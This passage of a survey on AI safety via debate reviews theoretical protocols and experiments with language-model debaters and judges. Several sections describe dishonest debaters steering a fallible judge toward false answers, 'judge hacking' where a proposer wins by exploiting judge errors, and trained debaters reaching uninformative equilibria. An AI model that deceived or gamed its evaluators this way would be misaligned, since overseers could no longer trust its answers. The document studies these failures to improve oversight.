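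This version requires that if errors shift each judgement's probability by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. For an argument with T steps, K can be as large as roughly T, since many small errors can add up. The number of judgements grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

The number of judgements is fixed but can be large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million samples even when K is 1, so nobody could run the protocol as written with human raters. Constants like these often reflect what is convenient to prove more than what is necessary, and the version that the team verified in Lean, a program that checks proofs, uses different ones.

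### Prover-estimator debate: the liar has to find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol meant to spare the debaters from having to write everything out. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns points if his estimates for a claim and for its parts are inconsistent in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a person judges the remaining small claim, and Alice wins or loses points in proportion to Bob's error.

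Suppose Alice's 1,000-step argument has one hidden flaw, and she divides it into ten parts, each part into ten smaller parts, and each smaller part into ten steps. Bob knows that her conclusion is false but doesn't know where the flaw is. He gives each of the ten parts a 90% chance of being true, each of the hundred smaller parts 99%, and each step 99.9%. If Alice bets that he is too pessimistic about a step, she gains 0.001 points 999 times out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 points the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She could profit only by knowing something about the flaw's location that Bob's estimates don't reflect, and the proof deals with this by letting Bob consult copies of Alice. If neither side can locate the flaw, Bob now wins.

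The drawback is that Bob can attack true arguments in the same way. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true and the conclusion depends on every one of them. Bob can still give each step a probability of 99.9% and the conclusion 0%. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but because he is almost right about every step, Alice gains only 0.001 points when she catches him in the last round.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. If a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims, Bob can overturn it for certain by claiming that one of them is wrong and giving each a 10% chance of being that one, so ρ is 10. If two thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do, Bob has to overturn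 a quarter of the positive studies to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4 whether there are 30 studies or 3,000.

If Alice can answer every sub-claim she raises and her argument is stable, she can secure a minimum score against any Bob, however powerful. If she is lying, some Bob with not much more computing power than she has can hold her score down on average. This second guarantee doesn't require stability, so Alice can't protect a lie by making her argument unstable. The protocol errs by rejecting true but unstable arguments.

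Like doubly-efficient debate, the theorem covers only questions whose answers have arguments of polynomial length, which people could verify in principle. The gain is that nobody has to write those arguments out. It comes with several weaknesses:

- Bob's computing cost includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. With ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion, so Alice has to divide her argument into only a few parts at a time.
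- The theorem only establishes that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him with a training procedure that nobody can run, since it needs the true answers at every step.
- Bob has to respond to a strategy that Alice has already committed to, an arrangement called a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.
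- The guarantee concerns an average over questions, and the conditions for it are strict. To guarantee that Alice's answers are more than 95% accurate when ρ is 4 and there are three levels, the stability condition may fail on at most about one question in 25,600.

The theorem is also recent, and an earlier preprint had an error in it, which is a reason for some caution. The error came from defining stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

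### The October 2026 protocol: sample a claim at random

Two of those three co-authors lead the next paper. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, showed that stability is the same thing as *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity that complexity theorists already used to measure how easily a few changed inputs can flip a function's output. This led them to a simpler protocol:

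1. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says whether each one is true.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.
4. At the bottom, a person judges a single claim.

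Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a modelling assumption, so most of them do. If most don't, she must have lied about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of hitting a lie. If she had said that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single lie could have changed the result, and Bob would win by pointing that out, even without knowing which paper she lied about.

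If ρ is 4 and each claim splits into 99 sub-claims at each of two levels, there are 9,801 claims at the bottom, and one debate catches a false conclusion with a probability of at least 1 in 16. Running the debate 47 times raises this to at least 95%.

This protocol covers the same questions as prover-estimator debate and still requires Alice to be able to answer every sub-claim in her argument, but its guarantee holds for each question separately. Honest play is also a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Bob no longer needs a strategy tailored to Alice, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

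They also proved that no other protocol can do much better without knowing more about how people judge. If every split in an argument has sensitivity ρ and there are d levels, checking it takes on the order of ρᵈ judgements, even if an honest Bob helps and the checker can see the whole argument. The proof assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different. In the 1,000-step argument where every step matters, a checker that is right 90% of the time must evaluate at least 800 steps. The 800 include steps that Bob checks by predicting a person's answer, so the bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate, which shifts the work from the judge to Bob.

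For this kind of argument, the obfuscation problem therefore has no efficient solution as long as the debaters can only ask for human judgements and cannot see how those judgements are made. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but they do not say how.

### What experiments have tried

The 2023, 2025 and October 2026 papers prove theorems about protocols and report no debates between language models. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, appear to have published the only experiment on any of the three protocols. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to play prover-estimator debate. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or into equilibria in which the debate carried no information. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which leaves open whether training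 will find the right Bob, but it suggests that training may not.

There seems to be no published test of doubly-efficient debate or the October 2026 protocol with language models, and nobody seems to have measured how stable real arguments are. The drug studies and the 99 papers are hypothetical examples. To measure stability, researchers could break real arguments into sub-claims and work out how many would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail. They could also ask two models how likely each step is to be true and compare the answers, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend for experiments with their protocol.

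The nearest evidence, from the physics debates of 2020, isn't encouraging. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments. With less than half of each expanded, each argument already had around 30 claims, and a mistake in any one of many claims could undermine the whole argument. On the claims at the bottom, the two sides were never further apart than about 100% against 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Unless the debaters could find a more stable way to argue for the same conclusions, the two protocols that rely on stability would reject these arguments even though their conclusions are true.

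Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the optimistic possibility that the important questions fall into two groups. Some depend on every step of an argument but are precise enough for a machine-checked proof, as in mathematics. The others rest on a lot of noisy evidence, so their arguments are stable. The puzzle about the melting ice cube doesn't fit neatly into either group, because its answer depends on a chain of steps stated in ordinary language.

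## Optimal play approximated by search and sampling

In the theorems, debaters are measured against the strongest possible opponent, and nobody has such an opponent for a debate in ordinary language. But there is a standard way to measure how far a debater falls short of optimal play, which is to hold its strategy fixed, find the strategy that does best against it, and see how much that strategy wins.

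### Measuring the distance from optimal play

A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. If Alice and Bob each win half of their debates against each other, they could both be excellent or both be poor. To find out, one can hold each player's strategy fixed and search for the strategy that beats it most often. Suppose the best response to Alice wins 70% of the time and the best response to Bob wins 65%. At an equilibrium these two win rates would add up to exactly 100%. Here they add up to 135%, and half of the excess, 17.5 points, is the pair's *exploitability*, which is zero only if both play optimally.

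Debaters with zero exploitability can still give false answers if the judge is mistaken.

Computing an exact best response requires searching the whole game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, describe this as barely feasible for one form of two-player poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and as hopeless for no-limit poker (about 10¹⁶⁰) or Go (about 10¹⁷⁰). They instead fix one player's strategy, which makes the game an ordinary learning problem for the other player. They then train an exploiter, using reinforcement learning combined with search, to look for a strategy that beats the fixed one.

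The exploiter's gain is only a lower limit on what a perfect opponent could gain, because the exploiter may miss weaknesses. In two games small enough to check exactly, neural-network exploiters gained between 86% and 97% of what a perfect opponent would have. In a simplified no-limit poker game, against a player who always calls, the exploiter gained only 69%.

Head-to-head results can also mislead. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, a trained agent lost to a near-equilibrium player by only 0.72 points a game, but its exploitability was 2.39 points, slightly worse than that of a player choosing moves at random.

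Timbers and colleagues also trained an exploiter that learned to exploit their own version of AlphaZero, the program for chess, Go and shogi. This matters for debate because Irving and colleagues cite AlphaZero as a reason to expect that training can get close to optimal play. The result doesn't show that AlphaZero is weak, because a chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The amount of training the exploiter needed therefore matters too.

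For debate, the equivalent test would freeze a debater and train an opponent to beat it in front of the same judge. None of the experiments below did this with language models. They searched for good arguments without training the debaters, and they differ greatly in how much of the game they could search.

### Debating a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2018 on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Both debaters see the whole image, and the judge sees nothing at first. Each debater names a digit, and then they take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has four or six. They may reveal only nonzero pixels, those with some ink, and can't alter them. The judge, a small neural network, picks whichever of the two digits the pixels support more strongly, and the debater who named it wins.

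Irving and colleagues trained the judge in advance on randomly chosen nonzero pixels, then froze it. The judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four.

The debaters needed no training because a tree search chose their moves. Before each move, the search tried 10,000 continuations, played each one to the end of the game and used the judge to determine the winner. The debaters had full access to the judge and the test images, so they modelled the limiting case of debaters that generalize perfectly from their training.

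One debater always argued for the true digit and the other always lied. In the main version, the liar had to commit to one false digit before either debater revealed a pixel. Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. Taking the best of nine noisy results biases the outcome toward the liar, so they averaged three runs of each game. In the version without commitment, the liar won if the judge's top choice among all ten digits was any wrong digit.

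| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | First to move | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | honest | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | honest | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When debaters had to commit to a digit in advance, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Without commitment, the gain was much smaller, and an honest debater who had to move first with four pixels barely did better than random pixels. A liar who hasn't committed can wait to see which pixels have been revealed and then steer the judge towards whichever false digit fits them best. For the same reason, Alice may not switch from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through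 the vacation debate.

The successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An 8 has ink in most of the places where a 5 does, and in others too, so the best evidence against the 8 is a blank spot where its stroke should be, but the rules didn't allow the honest debater to reveal blank pixels.

The search was strong but imperfect. An MNIST digit has about 150 nonzero pixels on average, which makes about 14 billion possible sets of six. With 10,000 continuations, the search could try every option for the last pixel many times, but each candidate for the first pixel fewer than 70 times. Averaging the three runs raised the honest side's score from 87.7% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 83.8% to 85.2% with four, so noise in the search had lowered the score by at least about one percentage point. Irving and colleagues didn't report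 how much a stronger search would gain, so the experiment has no measured exploitability.

### The same game, solved exactly

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a 2026 post, uses a game small enough to solve exactly, which removes the doubt about whether the search found optimal play. The game divides each image into 36 cells and reveals four, so there are only 58,905 possible selections. A computer can record the frozen judge's verdict on each one, then work backwards from the end of the game to find the best move in every position. The first debater commits to a class, such as a digit, and the second tries to lower the judge's confidence in it. Exploitability is zero because both debaters play the best moves.

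The remake adds two comparisons to the 2018 experiment. One is consultancy, in which a single agent picks the class and the four cells that win the judge's highest confidence. The other uses no strategy and takes the top class after averaging the judge's opinion over every possible selection. The post reports results for every method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and on a "whitened" version of each, altered so that a simple linear classifier could do no better than guess. The table gives the percentage of images each method classified correctly.

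| Images | Judge, one random selection | Judge, averaged over all selections | Consultancy | Debate, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

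Debate beats consultancy in all six rows, sometimes by more than 20 points, but it beats the plain average in only three, each time by less than two points. Irving and colleagues compared debate only with the first column, a judge looking at one random selection, and their jump from 48.2% to 85.2% looks less impressive next to the second column. The judge sees different things in the two set-ups, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, some of the 2018 gain probably came from consulting the judge about a great many sets of pixels, which doesn't need an opponent.

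The post suggests that the opponent mainly stops the first agent from reaching the rare selections that fool the judge. Its experiments also varied the agents' skill by having them choose at random among their best few options and changing how many options that included. As the consultant got stronger, its choice of class became less accurate, by 3 to 23 points depending on the images, while accuracy under debate stayed about level. So perfect play against a fixed, fallible judge can make a single agent less accurate, and an opponent prevents most of that loss without adding much that the judge didn't already know.

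In the post, debate no longer had a meaningful advantage over consultancy when the judge was trained on the kind of evidence each protocol produces. The judge kept changing in these runs, and the full calculation was too slow to repeat each time. The agents instead searched 1,296 plays per image, about 0.4% of the two-turn game, so these runs are further from optimal play.

Under one rule used in these runs, both debaters name a class before showing any evidence, and a debater wins if its class scores higher than its opponent's. The second debater's best option against a strong true answer is then to name the same class, which leaves neither side anything to gain from its choice of cells. The judge, which in this version couldn't see the debaters' claims, was right only about 58% of the time, no better than with random cells, although the first debater's answer was right about 90% of the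 time. The post's remedy is to have the second debater name its class only after all the cells have been revealed.

### Why the method stops at small games

A pixel game lasts four to six turns, with a few dozen or a few hundred possible moves at each. Its judge is a program that a computer can run millions of times very quickly. Debates in natural language have none of these advantages. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a single 35-word statement has more possible versions than no-limit poker has decision points. Most are gibberish, but nobody can list the ones that aren't. A person who takes ten minutes to judge a debate would need about 70 days without sleep to score the 10,000 continuations used to choose one move.

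Revealing a pixel also differs from making an argument in words. A revealed pixel is always true, though a liar can choose it selectively, whereas a sentence can be false, ambiguous or irrelevant. A sentence can also save the judge some reasoning. The 2026 post points out that a judge with unlimited computing power and only four cells would have no use for arguments, since it could work out every argument from the cells. Debate might therefore help most when the judge lacks thinking time, while pixel games test a judge who lacks evidence. As a minimal substitute for words, one experiment in the post let the agents attach a bit of their choice, 0 or 1, to each cell. The judge used the bits, but they mostly repeated the first agent's claim, and accuracy hardly changed.

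### Equilibria of games too large to list

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how well a player can do in such a game with an *oracle*, a hypothetical device that returns the best response to everything the opponent has done so far. The paper measures success by *regret*, the difference between what a player earned over many rounds and what the best single action, repeated every round, would have earned. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret shrinks to zero, their average behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

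An oracle that always gives the exact best response is not enough, because using it in the obvious way makes a player predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows that you will play the best response to their past moves can beat you in every round. Cleverer uses don't help in general, since earlier work had shown that an efficient algorithm with this oracle still needs time proportional to the square root of N, where N is the number of possible actions.

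Adding random noise to the payoffs before the oracle chooses fixes this. Regret after T rounds is then at most about √(T ln N). If N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the square root of N is 2⁵⁰⁰, which is impractically large, but ln N is only 693, so average regret falls to 0.05 after roughly 280,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Chen and colleagues also found an algorithm that controls a stricter kind of regret at the same time, although ordinary regret is enough for zero-sum games like debate.

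They then tested whether noise helps in actual debates, using 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge, and only the debaters could read the passage. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds, and the judge gave a probability for each answer along the way. In one condition, each debater saw a slightly randomised version of these probabilities. In another, the debaters chose their words with some randomness instead of always taking the most likely word. A third condition combined the two, and only there was the judge significantly more likely to choose the correct answer than in debates without noise (p = 0.045, one-tailed).

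This is weak evidence. After three attempts, a cautious reader would want a p-value below about 0.017. The test's conditions also differ greatly from the theorem's. GPT-3.5 isn't an oracle, and the experiment included no search for the best reply and no repeated play of the same game, so how far the debaters were from a best response is unknown. Slightly random wording may have helped for a more ordinary reason, such as making the debaters less repetitive.

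### Sampling fifty arguments and keeping the best

Sampling can approximate a best response in language without an oracle. In *best-of-N*, a model writes N candidate arguments and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Earlier debate experiments, such as those by Khan and colleagues, did this for one speech at a time, with a placeholder where the opponent's speech would go. Arcadia Alignment, whose scalable oversight team published its first results in 2026, did it for both sides of the same game.

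Their game has a proposer, who offers a solution to a problem, and a critic, who argues that it is wrong. In the longest version the proposer also gets a rebuttal. For each question, the procedure is:

1. A language model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which takes over 50,000 calls to the model.
2. The judge, a weaker model, reads each complete exchange and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability it gives to "yes", as a share of the two.
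3. Working from the end of the exchange, the method calculates what each critique is worth once the proposer has picked its best of several rebuttals.
4. It then calculates what each solution is worth once the critic has picked the critique that lowers the score most.
5. The proposer picks the solution that is worth the most.

Suppose a wrong solution scores 0.9 when the judge sees it alone and 0.2 after its most damaging critique, while a correct one scores 0.7 and then 0.6. A proposer will submit the wrong solution if it faces only the judge, but the correct one if it expects a good critic. Arcadia Alignment therefore measures the proposer's accuracy, meaning how often it picks a correct solution. It treats the judge's accuracy as less important, because a judge can be wrong fairly often and still reward good solutions more than bad ones on average.

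The main runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge, on 28 questions. These were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Lean proofs from miniF2F, and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, chosen because Sonnet 4.6 solved them at most 60% of the time. Debates cost about $500 per question.

Optimising the proposer against the judge alone had mixed results. On the puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points. On the programming problems, the proposer won more often but was right less often, which is *judge hacking*, or winning by exploiting the judge's errors. Adding a critic largely fixed this. When the judge saw a critique, it approved fewer but better solutions, both in programming and in the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on the proofs. Longer transcripts don't explain the gains on programming and puzzles,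 because debate also beat proposers that had more tokens to think with. On the proofs, the extra thinking worked better than debate.

Optimising the critic by choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, instead of one at random, changed the proposer's accuracy by less than the margin of error in all three domains. The pattern held for other debaters and judges. Arcadia Alignment doesn't take this as proof that a strong critic is useless, because the estimates get noisier as the selection gets stricter, and the proposer may not have been under enough pressure for a better critic to matter.

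Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, when the critic worked out a concrete input on which the program failed. One problem is to find how long a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one sample answer. In a weak critique, the critic tried some small cases and concluded that the formula matched them all, which left the judge's score at 0.59. The strongest critique lowered the score to zero by citing a tree of three points, for which the formula gives 6 and the critic calculated 4. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and then four on average to reach the other. The critic was right that the formula fails, but it convinced the judge with a miscalculation. On another problem, no critique contained a working counterexample, and optimising the critic lowered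 accuracy.

The sampled critic is well short of the best critic that the same model could play, so the null result applies to modest improvements in the critic. Ten draws from a pool of 50 have an 18% chance of including the pool's most damaging critique, and the pool contains only what the model happens to write. If the model finds the decisive counterexample once in a thousand attempts, 50 attempts will include it about 5% of the time. Arcadia Alignment also switched off the model's hidden reasoning to save money, so the critic did its thinking in front of the judge. It often raised several false objections, giving the judge reason to doubt it, before reaching a real one. Best-of-N also doesn't show what a model would learn across many questions, such as a trick that works on the judge everywhere. Arcadia Alignment treats success with best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for success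 in reinforcement learning.

A follow-up comment under the study separates two ways extra critiques might help. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques can give a steadier estimate of each solution, and sampling more critiques can let the critic find its most damaging attack. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the strongest attack added very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Similarly, in the pixel game with perfect play, averaging the judge over random selections did nearly as well as debate, or better.

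## Whether the debater with the true answer has the advantage

The idea that truth has the advantage in a debate can mean three different things:

- Between equally skilled debaters, the one with the true answer wins more often than the one with a false answer.
- This advantage grows as the debaters get better.
- A debater who is free to choose its answer will choose the true one, because a false one would win less often.

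Only the claim about debaters who choose their own answers describes the honest equilibrium that Irving and colleagues hoped for in 2018. Most experiments test the other two claims, because the experimenters assign each debater an answer to defend.

A small calculation connects win rates to free choice. Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, and the true answer beats the false one with probability p when both debaters argue as well as they can. If both give the same answer, each has an even chance. Alice's chances of winning are then:

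| Alice's answer | Bob gives the true answer | Bob gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| true | 50% | p |
| false | 1 − p | 50% |

Let p be the chance that a debater with the true answer beats one with a false answer. If p is above 50%, each debater does better with the true answer, whatever the other does, and if p is below 50%, each does better by lying. Honesty is therefore the equilibrium only on questions where p is above 50%, and a high average over many questions doesn't guarantee that p is above 50% on each one. If a question has several false answers, the true one has to beat each of them more than half the time.

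### Why most experiments assign the sides

Irving and colleagues had one debater argue honestly and the other lie, because people may tell the truth out of habit even when a lie would have won, and a debate between two honest people reveals little about lying. They reasoned that if the honest debater wins against any liar, honesty is the optimal strategy, and a system trained to play optimally would become honest.

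The argument that the truthful debater has the advantage requires it to beat any liar, whatever lie the liar tells. Beating one particular liar who tells one particular lie is much weaker evidence. The handwritten-digit experiment in "AI safety via debate" came fairly close to the full test because it tried every false digit, and some lie still succeeded on more than a tenth of the images.

They also built a website where two people debate whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, and the debaters can say whatever they like, but each may reveal a single pixel. Suppose Alice says, truthfully, that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue for a dog, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green just above or below the spot. Bob now needs another lie that fits both the photograph and his earlier lies. Eventually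 they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it.

In informal games, Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" once the players knew the game, and the honest side usually won. They left a formal experiment for later.

### A model in which the debaters choose their answers

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied free choice mathematically. They call a debate *truth-promoting* if every equilibrium leads to the true answer. In the simplest version of their model, the world is a list of facts and the answer to a question depends on some of them:

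1. Both debaters see all the facts, and each names an answer between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a statement is true.
2. They take turns revealing one fact at a time, for N rounds.
3. The judge, who began with accurate probabilities, updates them correctly on each fact and reaches a final number.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to that number wins, by the difference between the two distances.

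The debaters never misstate a fact, because the judge could check it and punish them. They can only choose which facts to reveal.

Suppose engineers ran several safety checks on a bridge, and a judge must decide whether it passed all of them. It did, but the judge initially thinks it had an even chance of passing each one.

With five checks and five rounds, Alice does best by telling the truth. She can answer "certainly yes" and reveal all five results herself, so nothing Bob reveals can change the judge's conclusion. Any other answer would be further from the judge's final number. Kovařík and Carey proved that debate is truth-promoting whenever the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds.

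With ten checks and five rounds, the debate does not favour telling the truth. Alice can reveal only five passes, and Bob spends his turns on irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the paint. The judge then thinks there is a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, that the bridge passed the other five checks. If Alice answered "certainly yes" and Bob answered 3%, Bob wins without lying or making a good argument. Both debaters can see this in advance, so both answer 3%, even though they know that the bridge passed every check.

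Kovařík and Carey also describe questions on which the judge can't make progress. If the question is whether an odd number of checks passed, the judge's estimate stays at 50% until the last result is revealed. A dishonest debater can also stall. Bob might reveal that the instrument for the third check was faulty, and Alice would then have to use a turn to reveal that someone had repaired it before the check. In their model, a problem can take one turn to raise and several to answer.

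Debate works better when the judge has to weigh independent pros and cons. Each debater presents its strongest evidence, and the judge's error depends on the difference between what the two sides had to leave out. If both sides leave out about the same amount, the judge gets close to the truth.

The ten-check failure comes partly from the rules of the model. Alice can't claim that the bridge passed all ten checks and challenge Bob to name one it failed. If she could, and the judge concluded from Bob's silence that she was right, she would win in one exchange. The model's judge doesn't draw such conclusions, because it treats the facts as though nobody had selected them. Kovařík and Carey think that broad claims like this one, which an opponent can try to refute, are probably critical to debate's success. The cat-and-dog game allows such claims, as does the prime-counting debate, in which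 Alice commits to a total before Bob attacks any part of it.

### Debates about stories the judge can't read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is the largest early test of whether language models win debates more often when they argue for the true answer. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the judge couldn't. Each question came from the QuALITY dataset and had two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had found most tempting. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and that fewer than half of readers had answered correctly after 45 seconds with the story.

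The debaters wrote simultaneously in three rounds, with up to 150 words each per round. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. In consultancy, the model defended the wrong answer half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. Consultants got 300 words per round, so the judge read about the same amount in both set-ups.

The table gives the judges' accuracy when GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, wrote the arguments.

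| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 92.5% | about 89%, in an earlier study |

A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, and the model judge in consultancy did little better. Khan and colleagues chose 21 human judges from a group of 30 by how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their verdicts, without using the correct answers. These judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether they only read the transcript (p = 0.001) or could also ask questions (p = 0.048).

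These results are good evidence that the true side has an advantage when the debaters can show evidence they can't fake. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, model judges became less accurate because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When they kept only the quotations and removed the arguments, the judges were much more accurate than with both. In this experiment, then, the true side's advantage came from the text, and free argument reduced it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

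Some of the advantage may also come from the models' training to be honest, because they sometimes conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. If a model always conceded in that position, the judge would be right every time, but the experiment would not show whether lying is hard. Khan and colleagues chose these stories partly because models conceded less often on them than on science or general-knowledge questions, and they adjusted the instructions to reduce concessions further.

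### What happened as the debaters improved

To test whether the truth's advantage grows with skill, Khan and colleagues needed debaters of many different strengths. They made 20 from four language models in two ways, sometimes combined:

- **Best-of-N**, with up to 32 versions of each speech. GPT-4-Turbo, which couldn't see the story, did the scoring.
- **Critique and refinement.** A model that could see the story wrote up to 16 criticisms of a speech, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the speech.

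Best-of-N worked better, though the gains stopped at about 16 versions. The choice of language model mattered more than either technique.

The debaters then played a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. From the results, Khan and colleagues calculated two Elo ratings for each debater, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. In the Elo system, which is used in chess, a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. Every language model was more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and the gap between the two ratings was wider for stronger debaters.

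Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The two sides were equally skilled, and the judge's accuracy, which was the true side's win rate, rose with the debater's overall rating. The same trend appeared with two other models as judges. Having an opponent apparently reversed the effect of greater skill, since in consultancy the judge's accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. It fell because the extra selection helped consultants with the wrong answer most.

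The evidence from human judges is more limited. Khan and colleagues also had people judge debates between copies of each of two weaker debaters, and the judges were less accurate than when copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, whose ratings differed by 139 points, more than twice the gap between the better of the two and GPT-4-Turbo. People and models may find different arguments persuasive.

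The stronger debaters were still far from optimal. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, the correct debater had usually argued badly. It had chosen quotations poorly in 67% of these cases and hadn't properly answered its opponent in 26%. Better play would fix some of these errors, but it would also help the dishonest debater. Khan and colleagues call their result weak evidence that optimal play would produce true answers. They tested debaters only up to GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32, so the experiment doesn't establish that the trend continues with stronger ones.

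### Why a high win rate is not an equilibrium

An accuracy of 76% does not show that honesty is a debater's best strategy on every question. Suppose the true side wins 90% of the time on 80 questions out of 100 and 20% of the time on the other 20, for an average of 76%. A debater that could choose its answer and knew which questions were which would win most often by telling the truth on the 80 and lying on the 20. If the true side instead won 60% of the time on every question, the judge would be less accurate, but honesty would be the best choice on all 100.

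The human results suggest that some questions are of the unfavourable kind. In 26% of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% a reader had to infer it from things the story never stated. More skilful debaters might not help on these questions, just as Alice can't prove that the bridge passed ten checks by revealing five.

Assigning the sides also limits what the dishonest debater can do. Khan and colleagues gave it one tempting wrong answer, whereas a debater choosing freely could pick any falsehood, including one designed for a particular judge. They did not search for the best response to the honest debater either, so the tournament tested only the lies that the models happened to write.

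Khan and colleagues have solid evidence that the debater with the true answer won more often on their questions, and decent evidence that this advantage grew with the debaters' skill over the range they tested. To extend this result to debaters who choose which answer to defend, they would need to know that the true answer beats every false one on each question, however well the opponent argues.

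### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

A debater may not believe the true answer it is assigned, or may believe a false one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that lying requires believing that what you say is false. They therefore tested whether models argue better for positions they hold, using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas.

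Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions and asked each of four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) every question five times. They counted each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145. This method, which they describe as relatively weak, measures whether a model answers consistently, and that is not quite the same as believing the answer.

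The models then debated each other over three turns each, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When both debaters spoke simultaneously, all four models had higher Elo ratings when defending their own position than when arguing against it. The same pattern appeared in consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Their other results make this interpretation uncertain. GPT-5-chat compared the arguments each model had written for and against its own position on the same question. It usually preferred the arguments against the model's position, which it rated as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. Yet the models won more often when they argued for positions they held.

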